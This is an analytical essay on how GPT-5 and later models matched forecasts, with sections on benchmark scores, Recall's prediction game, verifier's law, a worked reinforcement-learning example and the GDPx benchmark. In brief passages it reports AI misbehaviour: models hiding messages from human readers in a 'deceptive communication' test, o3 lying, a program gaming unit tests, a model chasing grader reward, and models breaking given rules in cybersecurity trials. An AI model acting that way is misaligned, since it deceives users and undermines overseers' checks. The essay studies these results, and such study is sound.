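The leak also described why an earlier attempt at a successor to GPT-4o had failed. Changes to pretraining that worked on small models did not work on larger ones, and OpenAI was running short of high-quality text from the web. The company released the model, called Orion, as GPT-4.5.

Romero combined these hints into the best of the late forecasts. He expected GPT-5 to be good and people to be unfairly disappointed by it. He thought it would solve harder problems than earlier models could, an improvement most people can't check without the expertise of a world-class mathematician, but would still make everyday mistakes that anybody can spot.

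Altman did little to lower expectations. Before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars, without explaining it. On 6 August, the day before the release, he told journalists that using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). Murati had promised PhD-level ability only for specific tasks.

The two executives also disagreed about the older models. Murati had compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. According to Stark Insider (2025), Altman later compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student. Such comparisons can't measure the improvement from one model to the next if two people can rate the same model several years of education apart.

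### What arrived on 7 August

The table compares the main scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 launch, as reported by Stark Insider, with those OpenAI had published in February for GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o3-mini. The last column shows the share of the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 that o3-mini had already achieved.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Gain already made by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
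| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 61.0% | 74.9% | 69% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 79.7% | 88.4% (Pro version) | 75% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 87.3% | 94.6% | 91% |

The comparison is rough because the GPQA score is for GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version, and the two older models were tested on the 2024 mathematics exam while GPT-5 was tested on the 2025 one. Points are also harder to gain near the top of the scale. Adjusting for this by converting the scores to log-odds lowers the share of the improvement already made by o3-mini, a small model from the previous winter, but it is still most of the improvement, at about 66% in software, 65% in science and 82% in mathematics.

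The full o3, released in April, was even closer to GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 but only three above o3, so seven-eighths of the improvement since GPT-4 was already available when GPT-5 came out.

GPT-5 also had strong competition from other companies. *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, reviews the independent tests. In Epoch AI's run of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It matched models from Google and Elon Musk's xAI on GPQA, and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It led on Deep Research Bench, which tests research and analysis, but by less than the margin of error. On FrontierMath, it made an advance that Wildeford considered in line with the trend.

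Progress in the areas that Altman had named was uneven. Reasoning had improved greatly since GPT-4, though mostly through o1 and o3. On reliability, Wildeford found that GPT-5 made up facts noticeably less often than o3 and was less deceptive; he said o3 "told a lot of lies". Marcus, in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, pointed out that within hours users were posting ridiculous errors it had made.

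Both could easily be right. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If each of them asked one question a week and the share of wrong answers fell from 10% to 5%, users would still get 35 million wrong answers a week that they could share online.

GPT-5 showed little sign of a large gain in multimodality. Marcus found that it did well on several of his questions but did badly when he asked for images, such as a labelled diagram of a bicycle. Some of its defenders replied that ChatGPT was still using an older model to draw pictures. If so, the errors would not be GPT-5's, but the new release would not have improved this feature either.

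Personalisation briefly got worse because OpenAI removed its older models from the menu when it introduced GPT-5. It agreed to bring one back after 3,000 people signed a petition. The petition fits Altman's remark in 2024 that people want very different things from a model.

The claim about a PhD-level expert in any topic did not hold up when experts used GPT-5. Wildeford reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt found no noticeable improvement for his work, and that Jesse Richardson, whom Wildeford considers the world's best election forecaster, didn't find GPT-5 good at forecasting elections. Murati's narrower claim holds up better. Answering 88% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA is a specific task, and OpenAI achieved it four months before the date she gave. But GPQA doesn't test other things someone with a PhD can do, such as setting a good research question or noticing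 that an experiment has gone wrong.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 was the clearest test of a numerical forecast. Wildeford had predicted that METR would find a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, so his forecast was 27% too high. The error equals about ten weeks of progress at a doubling time of seven months.

This was a good forecast, but METR's range ran from one hour to four and a half hours, so the measurement would have looked much the same if GPT-5 had been well below the trend or well above it. METR's revised estimate of 214 minutes is higher than Wildeford had predicted for the old set of tasks. "On trend" can therefore only mean that GPT-5 did not clearly depart from the trend.

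### Was the step as large as the one before?

Altman's March 2024 forecast was close to right by METR's measure. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Counted in doublings, the second increase was about nine-tenths as large as the first, so the leaked claim that it was much smaller was wrong on this measure.

The insiders may still have been right about what they saw. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions, while GPT-4 could help a programmer or pass a bar exam. Someone who uses a model to draft emails will notice that change at once, but might never notice that the next model can fix a software fault that takes an engineer two hours, because they never ask it to.

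Gates was wrong to predict a plateau for the models as a whole, but he was nearly right about pretraining, because the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Marcus can reasonably claim to have been right about 2025, since there was no community consensus that GPT-5 was a huge leap in every area. But his definition helped him because it depended on how people felt about the model, and a large improvement spread over several releases may never feel like a huge leap. Marcus did admit one serious mistake, which was to think that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable.

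### Why it felt small

In the interview where he predicted a large step, Altman also explained why people might not notice it. He told Fridman that OpenAI aimed to avoid "shock updates to the world", was somehow failing to do so, and might release GPT-5 differently. He also said OpenAI would release other important models first. He expected a new method that would let a model think for longer about harder problems, but said the company had not yet "cracked the code".

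o1 and o3 were that method. Had OpenAI kept them private and then gone straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5, users would have seen the whole improvement in a day. Wildeford thinks that o1 should have had the name GPT-5, because it was the nearest thing to the kind of change that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. The models would have been exactly the same, and the history of GPT-5 would probably be a history of a success.

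OpenAI had also raised hopes in December 2024, when it first demonstrated o3 with results well beyond what people expected at the time, but the version it released in April was weaker. The Decoder reports that, according to The Information's sources, o3 lost ability when OpenAI adapted it for conversation, which in effect "dumbed down" the chat version. People who remembered the December scores therefore expected GPT-5 to go far beyond a version of o3 they had never used.

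Another difficulty was that "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was more than one model. Wildeford describes it as a quick model and a model that reasons at length, with a router that chooses between them for each request. With the router, people didn't have to know the difference between 4o and o4-mini. But if it sent a difficult question to the quick model, the user got a worse answer than o3 would have given and reasonably blamed GPT-5. Marcus reports that some users found the router a mess.

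The router affected people differently depending on what they had used before. Subscribers who had chosen o3 for everything now sometimes got the quick model. Free users, who by Wildeford's estimate were about 98% of all users, had mostly never chosen a reasoning model. He expected them to gain the most, by getting a faster, more accurate and easier-to-use model, but he thought the free version didn't reason at length. If he was right about that, few free users saw the abilities behind the scores in OpenAI's announcement.

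GPT-5 was also probably a smaller project than its name implied. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Wildeford guessed that its base was something like GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, because it answered too quickly to be built on a model as large as GPT-4.5. He also reasoned that OpenAI would not have enough computers for a run ten times the size of GPT-4.5's until at least the end of 2025, when it expected to finish the first phase of its Stargate data centres.

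This matters for judging the forecasts, because anyone who expected a great deal from GPT-5 on the grounds that each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more compute than the last was predicting the results of a training run that never took place. The release showed that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models without such a large increase in compute. How good a model trained with that increase would have been is still unknown.

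Wildeford had hoped to learn what a base model like GPT-4.5 could do with reasoning training, and was unsure whether OpenAI had avoided that combination for speed or because it didn't help. The later success of GPT-5.5, whose base model had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, suggested that it did help.

### Disappointing, on trend or a reason to expect slower progress

Disappointment was the most common reaction in the first days. One AI researcher told Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, that the model would be better and was a disappointment only relative to what people had expected. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket reacted more sharply, cutting OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of August from 75% to 14% within an hour, according to Marcus. Those odds also depended on what other companies might release, but the prospects for other releases can't have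 changed much in an hour.

Marcus called GPT-5 the latest incremental advance, barely better than Grok 4. He argued that it failed in the same ways as earlier models because all these models generalise poorly beyond their training data. He concluded that nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

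Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* makes a related argument by comparing models to cars, which pretraining builds and post-training tunes. In this comparison, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but when bigger pretraining runs stopped producing better cars, companies turned to tuning the ones they had. Marcus told Newport he had not heard many businesses say that the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones, even though the newer models scored higher on benchmarks.

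Wildeford agreed that GPT-5 was incremental, but he saw it as evidence of continued fast progress because it matched existing trends, which were already fast. He kept his median date for AGI at 2033. He did think GPT-5 counted strongly against the possibility that reinforcement learning would make models improve explosively during 2025, because GPT-5 should then have been far above the trend.

A reader objected to leaving the date unchanged. Forecasts of when something will happen usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the average later than the median. An on-trend result doesn't change the average but makes the forecaster more certain, so the median should move slightly later, towards the average. The reader conceded that the effect may be tiny.

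Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, changed his forecast of when AGI will arrive. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explained that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours.

He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days during 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. The 2025 pace was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but the data were also consistent with a single jump when o3 came out, followed by ordinary progress. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

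Greenblatt mainly forecast when AI would be able to do all AI research and development without people. He lowered his probability that this would happen by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The 2029 probability fell more because it had depended on rapid early progress. For models to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the beginning of 2028, the length of the tasks they can complete would need to double every 96 days, which he thought about 25% likely. Even then, he expected models to take substantially more than a year to go from succeeding at such tasks to replacing research engineers, and perhaps another three to 18 months to replace the researchers who decide what to try.

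Some readers thought Greenblatt was making too much of one release. One suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, and to undercut Anthropic on price, while developing better models in private. Greenblatt replied that most of the change in his dates came from the year as a whole, and that GPT-5 had merely prompted him to write it down (Redwood Research, 2025). Headlines that present his new dates as a judgment on GPT-5 therefore exaggerate how much it affected them.

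Wildeford's view best fits the models of the following year, though even he seems to have been a little too cautious. By November 2026, OpenAI had improved on GPT-5 by as much as GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, as measured by Epoch AI's index, and had done so in about half the time. This makes it unlikely that the technology had stopped improving.

Marcus was right about some nearer-term, more specific claims. He predicted that GPT-5 was unlikely to stay ahead of its rivals for more than a couple of months, and by November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached the same score on the index and Google's progress had alarmed people inside OpenAI. He was also right that gains from pretraining had stalled. But OpenAI's loss figures fell steeply in 2026, so he concluded too early that it was time to move on from the approach.

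Greenblatt's expected doubling time of 170 days looked about right at first. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, METR's revised horizons rose at a rate of about one doubling every six months. Progress seems to have been faster with later models. AISI's estimate of about four months is well below 170 days but longer than the 96 days Greenblatt thought unlikely, while METR's less certain estimate of 89 days would be shorter than both. His 15% for 2029 now looks low, though we won't know whether it was until closer to the date.

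### Recall's 7.8 million predictions

The company Recall collected far more forecasts of GPT-5 than anyone else. Before the release, 158,175 people played its game Recall Predict, guessing whether GPT-5 would beat each of 50 other models, such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5, at various skills. Recall's *Model Arena* (2025) reports that they made 7.8 million predictions, or about 49 each. After the launch, Recall ran the tests and compared the results.

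The players expected GPT-5 to win 72.4% of its contests, but it won 65.8%. In *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future*, Recall stresses this gap of 6.6 percentage points as a sign that people overestimate progress, calling it "systematic overestimation across domains".

Nearly all of the 6.6-point gap seems to come from one of the eight skills tested, "deceptive communication", in which a model scored higher if it hid messages from human readers when told to. The players expected GPT-5 to win 72% of these contests, and it won 24.4%. If all eight skills counted equally, this one accounts for about six of those points, and on the other seven the players expected GPT-5 to win an average of about 72.5% of contests and it won about 71.7%. They may still have overestimated GPT-5 on some of those seven skills and underestimated it on others.

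A model might also score low on deception because it refuses to hide a message rather than because it can't, and OpenAI would presumably be pleased with a refusal. Recall describes the result as showing less willingness to deceive. Players who assumed that a more capable model would be better at everything, including lying, misjudged how OpenAI trained it but may have judged its intelligence correctly.

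Players' individual predictions were right 65.9% of the time. GPT-5 won 65.8% of the contests, so someone who knew nothing about AI and picked GPT-5 every time would have done about as well.

The same problem affects Recall's praise for the 45,576 players who bet against the majority on deception. They were right in 76.6% of those predictions, and Recall wonders whether they were lucky or understood something. GPT-5 lost 75.6% of the deception contests, so anyone who always bet against it would have scored about the same. The players chose the right side but showed little further skill in picking which models would beat GPT-5.

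Recall also reports that 35.3% of players had a perfect record in at least one skill, but such records were bound to be common. If the 49 predictions were spread evenly over eight skills, each player made about six per skill. A player with a 66% chance of getting each prediction right would have an 8% chance of getting all six right in a given skill, and about an even chance of doing so in at least one of the eight.

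Recall gives a 95% confidence interval of 65.5% to 66.1% for GPT-5's win rate, which is far too narrow. With 50 opponents and eight skills, there were at most 400 different contests, however many people bet on them. Even if those contests were independent, the margin of error would be nearly five points either way. They weren't independent, because an unusually good or bad result for GPT-5 in one skill would affect all 50 of its contests in that skill.

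Players did best on ethics, which tested whether a model would keep to its ethical limits when a user asked it to bend them. They were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% on avoiding harm and 72.3% on whether a model would obey an instruction not to use em dashes, which many readers associate with AI writing. Recall calls the em dash test its "most predictable" on one page, although by its own figures players were right more often on the other two.

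Recall had a commercial interest in the results. It runs the Model Arena, where it tested GPT-5, and it argues in its report that a "credible reputation system" for AI could close the gap between what people expect and what they get. Nearly 5,000 members of its community contributed to the tests. Recall presents the tests as a new approach, so there is no long record of how well they measure ability. The players had also chosen to join a prediction game, and may have known more or less about AI than the public does.

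The choice of skills limits the experiment further. Besides the four already described, Recall tested compassionate communication, persuasiveness, document summarisation and JavaScript coding. Only the last is close to the areas in which OpenAI reported its largest gains, and none of the eight tested mathematics or science. Each contest also counted only as a win or loss, so a player could correctly predict that GPT-5 would beat Grok 4 at JavaScript without knowing by how much.

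## Which abilities are expected to improve most, and why?

Researchers commonly expect models to improve fastest at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can easily check. Developers can train a model on millions of such problems without paying people to mark the answers. The record since 2024 largely supports this expectation, but it doesn't reliably predict which abilities will improve most in any single release. GPT-6 Astra, for example, improved more at operating a computer than at writing software.

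### Why checking matters

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 study of emergent abilities, named the theory "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. For example, finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years.

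According to Wei, the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five conditions that help:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

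Most benchmarks fail the fifth condition because they mark each answer only as pass or fail, but Wei notes that averaging over many problems gives a graded score. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key for an exam or a set of tests for a program.

Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*, based on whether a model can practise a task. The model has to be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each one. The first requirement adds to Wei's list. A model can attempt the same equation a thousand times, but it can't restart a salary negotiation with a real employer that often.

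Karpathy expects creative work, strategy and tasks that need context and common sense to lag behind. Models can't practise these in the same way, so they have to imitate human examples or rely on skills they learned from other tasks.

Robots offer a rough test of whether it matters that a task can be restarted and practised repeatedly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in a software simulation called RLBench but only 12% of real household tasks. A simulated kitchen resets instantly, while a person has to clean up a real one between attempts. The simulation is also tidier than most kitchens, so lack of practice can't explain the whole gap.

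Neither Wei nor Karpathy measured how closely progress is related to ease of checking. Wei's main evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But he also points out that hard-to-check benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. That leaves few of them for comparison, so the solved benchmarks alone can't show that models succeeded because checking was easy.

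### One training step on a coding task

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The developer has prepared three tests. The function should return 2 for [3, 1, 2], 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2], and 7 for [7].

Developers of the leading models keep their exact methods private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described one, called GRPO, with its R1 model in January 2025. Stanford HAI explains that it compares a group of answers with one another, which avoids the need for a second model to judge them. A simplified step works like this:

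1. The model writes eight different programs. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
2. A computer runs every program on the three tests. Two programs pass all three and score 1. The other six score 0, perhaps because they forget to average the middle two numbers when the list has an even length.
3. The computer works out how much better or worse each program did than the group.
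4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two successful programs slightly more likely and the tokens in the other six slightly less likely.

For the third stage, the formula is:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful program gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the software reinforces or discourages a program.

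A model that trained for 1,000 steps, with 1,000 programming tasks in each step and eight attempts at each task, would write eight million programs. A large group of computers could test them all in a reasonable time, without anyone reading them. If the task were drafting contracts and a lawyer spent ten minutes on each draft, marking all eight million would take about 670 years of full-time work.

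The model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, because every advantage is zero. If the model solves a task half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. That share falls to 57% at a success rate of 10%, and to 8% at a success rate of 1%. Practice therefore works best on tasks the model already solves occasionally, which is one reason a better pretrained model gains more from reinforcement learning.

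The model also learns only what the tests reward. A program that recognises the three lists and returns the expected numbers would score 1 despite being useless for any other list. A correct program that no human could understand would also score 1. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that checking might be harder than training the models.

### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Mathematics fits the theory best. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers that a computer can check, even when finding them would take a mathematician days. Scores on Tier 4, the hardest tier, rose from almost zero to nearly perfect in 14 months.

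| Model | Date | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model when the tier was introduced | July 2025 | About 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% |

The first and last scores come from the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which adds that Astra later solved the tier's last problem unsolved by AI. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

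The 2025 and September 2026 models were tested on slightly different versions of Tier 4. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. This change explains little of the rise. The 2025 score represents two or three correct answers out of 50. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and were excluded, those answers would be only about 9% of the remaining problems.

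Programming also improved quickly, at least on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software faults in which tests check each repair. OpenAI's scores rose from 30.7% for GPT-4o to 74.9% for GPT-5. By December 2025, developers reported scores of 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*).

(One widely available figure is higher. Stanford HAI describes performance on this benchmark as rising to "close to 100%" in 2025, but it expresses its scores as a percentage of what humans achieve.)

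In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

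The flawed tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The slow progress around 80% may therefore be due more to the tests than to the models. A model that had memorized the expected fix could pass even a flawed test, so some of the highest scores may be partly due to memorization.

Professional software developers have seen smaller gains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Both increases are possible if writing code takes 36% of the time behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast cuts the total time to 77% of what it was, so a team can produce 30% more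 releases. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build and making sure it does what customers want, neither of which SWE-bench tests.

Abstract puzzles are a harder test of the theory because their designers try to prevent models from relying on practice. In ARC-AGI-2, a model gets a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. In December 2025, Buntz reported scores of 52.9% for GPT-5.2's Thinking version and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at 50 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures relayed by thezvi. The best publicly reported error rate fell by about nine-tenths in less than a year.

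Each grid puzzle in the earlier ARC-AGI tests has new rules, but answers are easy to check, and a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles. High scores could mean that models have become much better at reasoning, that they have practised on many grids, or both. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with game-like environments in an attempt to make such practice less useful.

Chip design may be next to improve quickly, because engineers have software that checks whether a redesigned circuit behaves like the original and measures its size, speed and power use. OpenAI says that changes proposed by its models cut the area of two parts of its Jalapeño chip by about 13% and 10%. It also reports improvements of up to 14% on a graphics chip design that the manufacturer AMD had already optimised heavily. OpenAI benefits from reporting good results, but AMD has put some of the changes into a design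 it sent for manufacturing.

### Abilities that are harder to check

If the theory were enough to predict a new release, software skills should have improved more than skills that are harder to check when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship. The table gives each gain in log-odds, which makes gains at different scores easier to compare.

| Ability | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
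|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.32 |
| Reading visual documents | GDP.pdf | 30.7% | 34.2% | 0.16 |
| Writing software | DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.07 |

Software skills improved least. The order could easily differ elsewhere, because these are three tests of one pair of models and OpenAI supplied the first and third sets of figures. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also found only a small gain in coding, of two points on its Coding Agent Index. Token use changed much more, with Astra using a third as many tokens as Sol. The practice may have made the model quicker at tasks it could already do.

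**Computer use** has also improved quickly. Stanford HAI reports that success on the original OSWorld, in which a model carries out tasks on an ordinary computer, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. On the newer version, Astra was more accurate than Sol and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Working in a spreadsheet is much less like mathematics than programming is, but a computer can still often check the result, for example by testing whether the file contains the right numbers.

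**Visual work** has lagged. *GDP.pdf* tests models on documents that professionals use. Surge AI, which produced the test and sells training data, lists at least seven models in joint first place, with scores from 30.6% to 35%, so the 3.5-point gain in the table may be mostly noise. On a simpler task, reading analogue clocks, Stanford HAI reports that the best model on the ClockBench test was correct 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

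The low score on reading clocks doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory well, because a developer could generate a million clock faces and check every answer at almost no cost. The score suggests that developers had not done this, or that the models couldn't detect the positions of the hands accurately enough for training to help.

Karpathy has since acknowledged that improvement also depends on what developers choose to train. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach) quotes him as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever developers put into the training. His example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because of what OpenAI chose to include. Developers can train an ability more easily when its results can be checked, but they still have to decide that it is worth training.

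**Factual reliability** is easier to check in short answers than in long ones. A computer can check whether a date of birth is correct, but Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

Reasoning training improves factual recall less than one might expect, even when the facts are short. On SimpleQA's factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o after a much larger pretraining run, while the small reasoning model o3-mini scored lower than both.

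Models are still far from dependable accuracy on a newer test. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them wrong only once. A user who asks a question once can't tell whether the model would answer it correctly every time.

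**Prose** has improved slowly, as far as anyone can measure. The best long record is Arena's votes, although they cover all kinds of requests and reward tone and layout as well as good writing. Stanford HAI gives OpenAI's best model of early 2023 a rating of 1,322, and the leader in November 2026 had 1,526. If the scale has stayed the same, voters would still prefer the 2023 model's answer about 24% of the time.

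The top rating has risen more slowly lately. It rose by about 98 points in the 13 months to March 2026, but by only 23 in the next eight months. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier were still climbing steeply during those eight months.

The newest models may have become worse at writing. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra's writing is "more direct and specific" and has less filler. But Every, a company whose 30 employees try new models on their own work, called the model "a real step back for writing", according to thezvi. One programmer he quotes thinks it writes much more clearly than Claude. This disagreement shows the difficulty with prose, since Wei's first condition is that people agree on what a good answer is.

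**Judgement in long projects** has improved on benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, which gives credit for partly completed professional work. It scored nine points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, where a model carries out scientific work through typed commands. Because the tests have different scales, the smaller gain on Agents' Last Exam is only weak evidence that judgement improved less than other abilities.

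Users give better evidence. thezvi finds the model poor at working out what users want and warns that it pursues whatever an AI grader would reward. Testers at Every found that it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its new models pleasant to work with.

A developer who can't check a task automatically can have another model grade the answers. This makes legal memos or business plans usable for reinforcement learning, but it makes Wei's fourth condition, that the result of the check should match real quality, harder to meet. The model then learns to write memos that get high grades, whether or not they are good. If thezvi is right about Astra, its faults could come from training on hard-to-check work rather than from a lack of such training.

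### How far gains carry over

Developers would not need to check everything if practice at mathematics also made a model better at law or planning. People often assume it does, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In Ruan and colleagues' study of pretrained models, a single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. If all pairs of tests are about equally correlated, this implies a correlation of 0.75 to 0.8 between any two, so one score would account for around 60% of the variation in another.

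That is a strong relationship, but it doesn't show that practice at one skill improves another. Larger models with better training text improve at most things at once, which could produce the same relationship. The models in the study also predate reasoning models, so the results can't show how reinforcement learning on mathematics affects other skills.

The relationship is probably weaker among the best models, which are similar in general ability. Lee reports separate scores for mathematics and software, on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

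The evidence for transfer is better within mathematics. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs, and people have to judge whether they hold. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal there in 2025 with 35 points, working entirely in ordinary language. A Google system had earned a silver with 28 points the year before. Skill at finding checkable answers seems to help with writing proofs, although the two tasks are closely related and Google may have trained on proofs directly.

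*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It found that the leading models were improving roughly in a straight line over time. By December 2025, according to Buntz, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of the tasks. A computer can't simply mark a sales presentation or a care plan, so this progress is evidence against the idea that models improve only at checkable work.

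GDPval doesn't show how the models improved. They may have carried over what they learned from mathematics and code, or OpenAI may have trained them on professional documents. GDPval's tasks also came with clear instructions and the relevant files, which real clients rarely provide.

The clocks and the complaints about Astra are evidence that skills don't always carry over from one task to another. A model that outperforms most mathematicians on difficult problems but misunderstands a simple request has not carried over everything it learned. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) blame OpenAI's heavy use of reinforcement learning with poor worked examples. If they are right, more practice at checkable tasks could even make a model worse to work with.

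Improvement at one task seems to carry over partly to others, most strongly to similar ones. A forecaster who expects the next model to be much better at mathematics should also expect some improvement in physics and data analysis, but can infer little about whether the model will write a good wedding speech.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPx

GDPx is a new benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology, chip design, software engineering and AI research. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the launch, models have up to eight hours for each task. In the finance tasks, they must find the relevant information among thousands of files.

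The results show how quickly the best models improved in November 2026, and how unevenly.

| Model | GDPx score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at launch | 12.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |

The first three scores come from SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site, and the other two come from Kan and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score, although OpenAI numbered it as a minor update. Yet the article announcing its victory describes it in the subtitle as "bad at SWE" (software engineering).

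Much of Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable 5.2, the previous best, came from a field called alignment, which tests whether a model respects rules and limits while it works. Astra scored 37.6% there, and Fable scored 9.3%. If the 11 fields count equally, that gap accounts for about 2.6 points of the lead. SemiAnalysis, quoted by thezvi, says that much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

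Kan and colleagues also published a ranking that excludes alignment, biology and cybersecurity, because safety filters sometimes block models in those fields. This ranking gives partial credit in law and finance, where nearly every model had scored zero at launch. OpenAI still came first, so its lead did not depend on its alignment result alone.

Astra may have improved at asking permission and still deserve its poor reputation for judgement, even though asking permission is a matter of judgement. A model can learn to ask before it opens a patient's records and still misread what its user wants from a slide presentation. thezvi is unconvinced that such tests measure alignment well. The starting point was also low. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the rules they had been given in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in the launch tests.

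The verifiability theory would predict a strong result in software engineering. One possible explanation for the shortfall is that GDPx requires more than a repair that passes a few tests. Another is that OpenAI devoted more of its training to science, where SemiAnalysis found many of Astra's gains. OpenAI says the model writes cleaner code than before, so it may have improved at software while its rivals improved more. Lee had already found the previous Astra behind Anthropic in this field.

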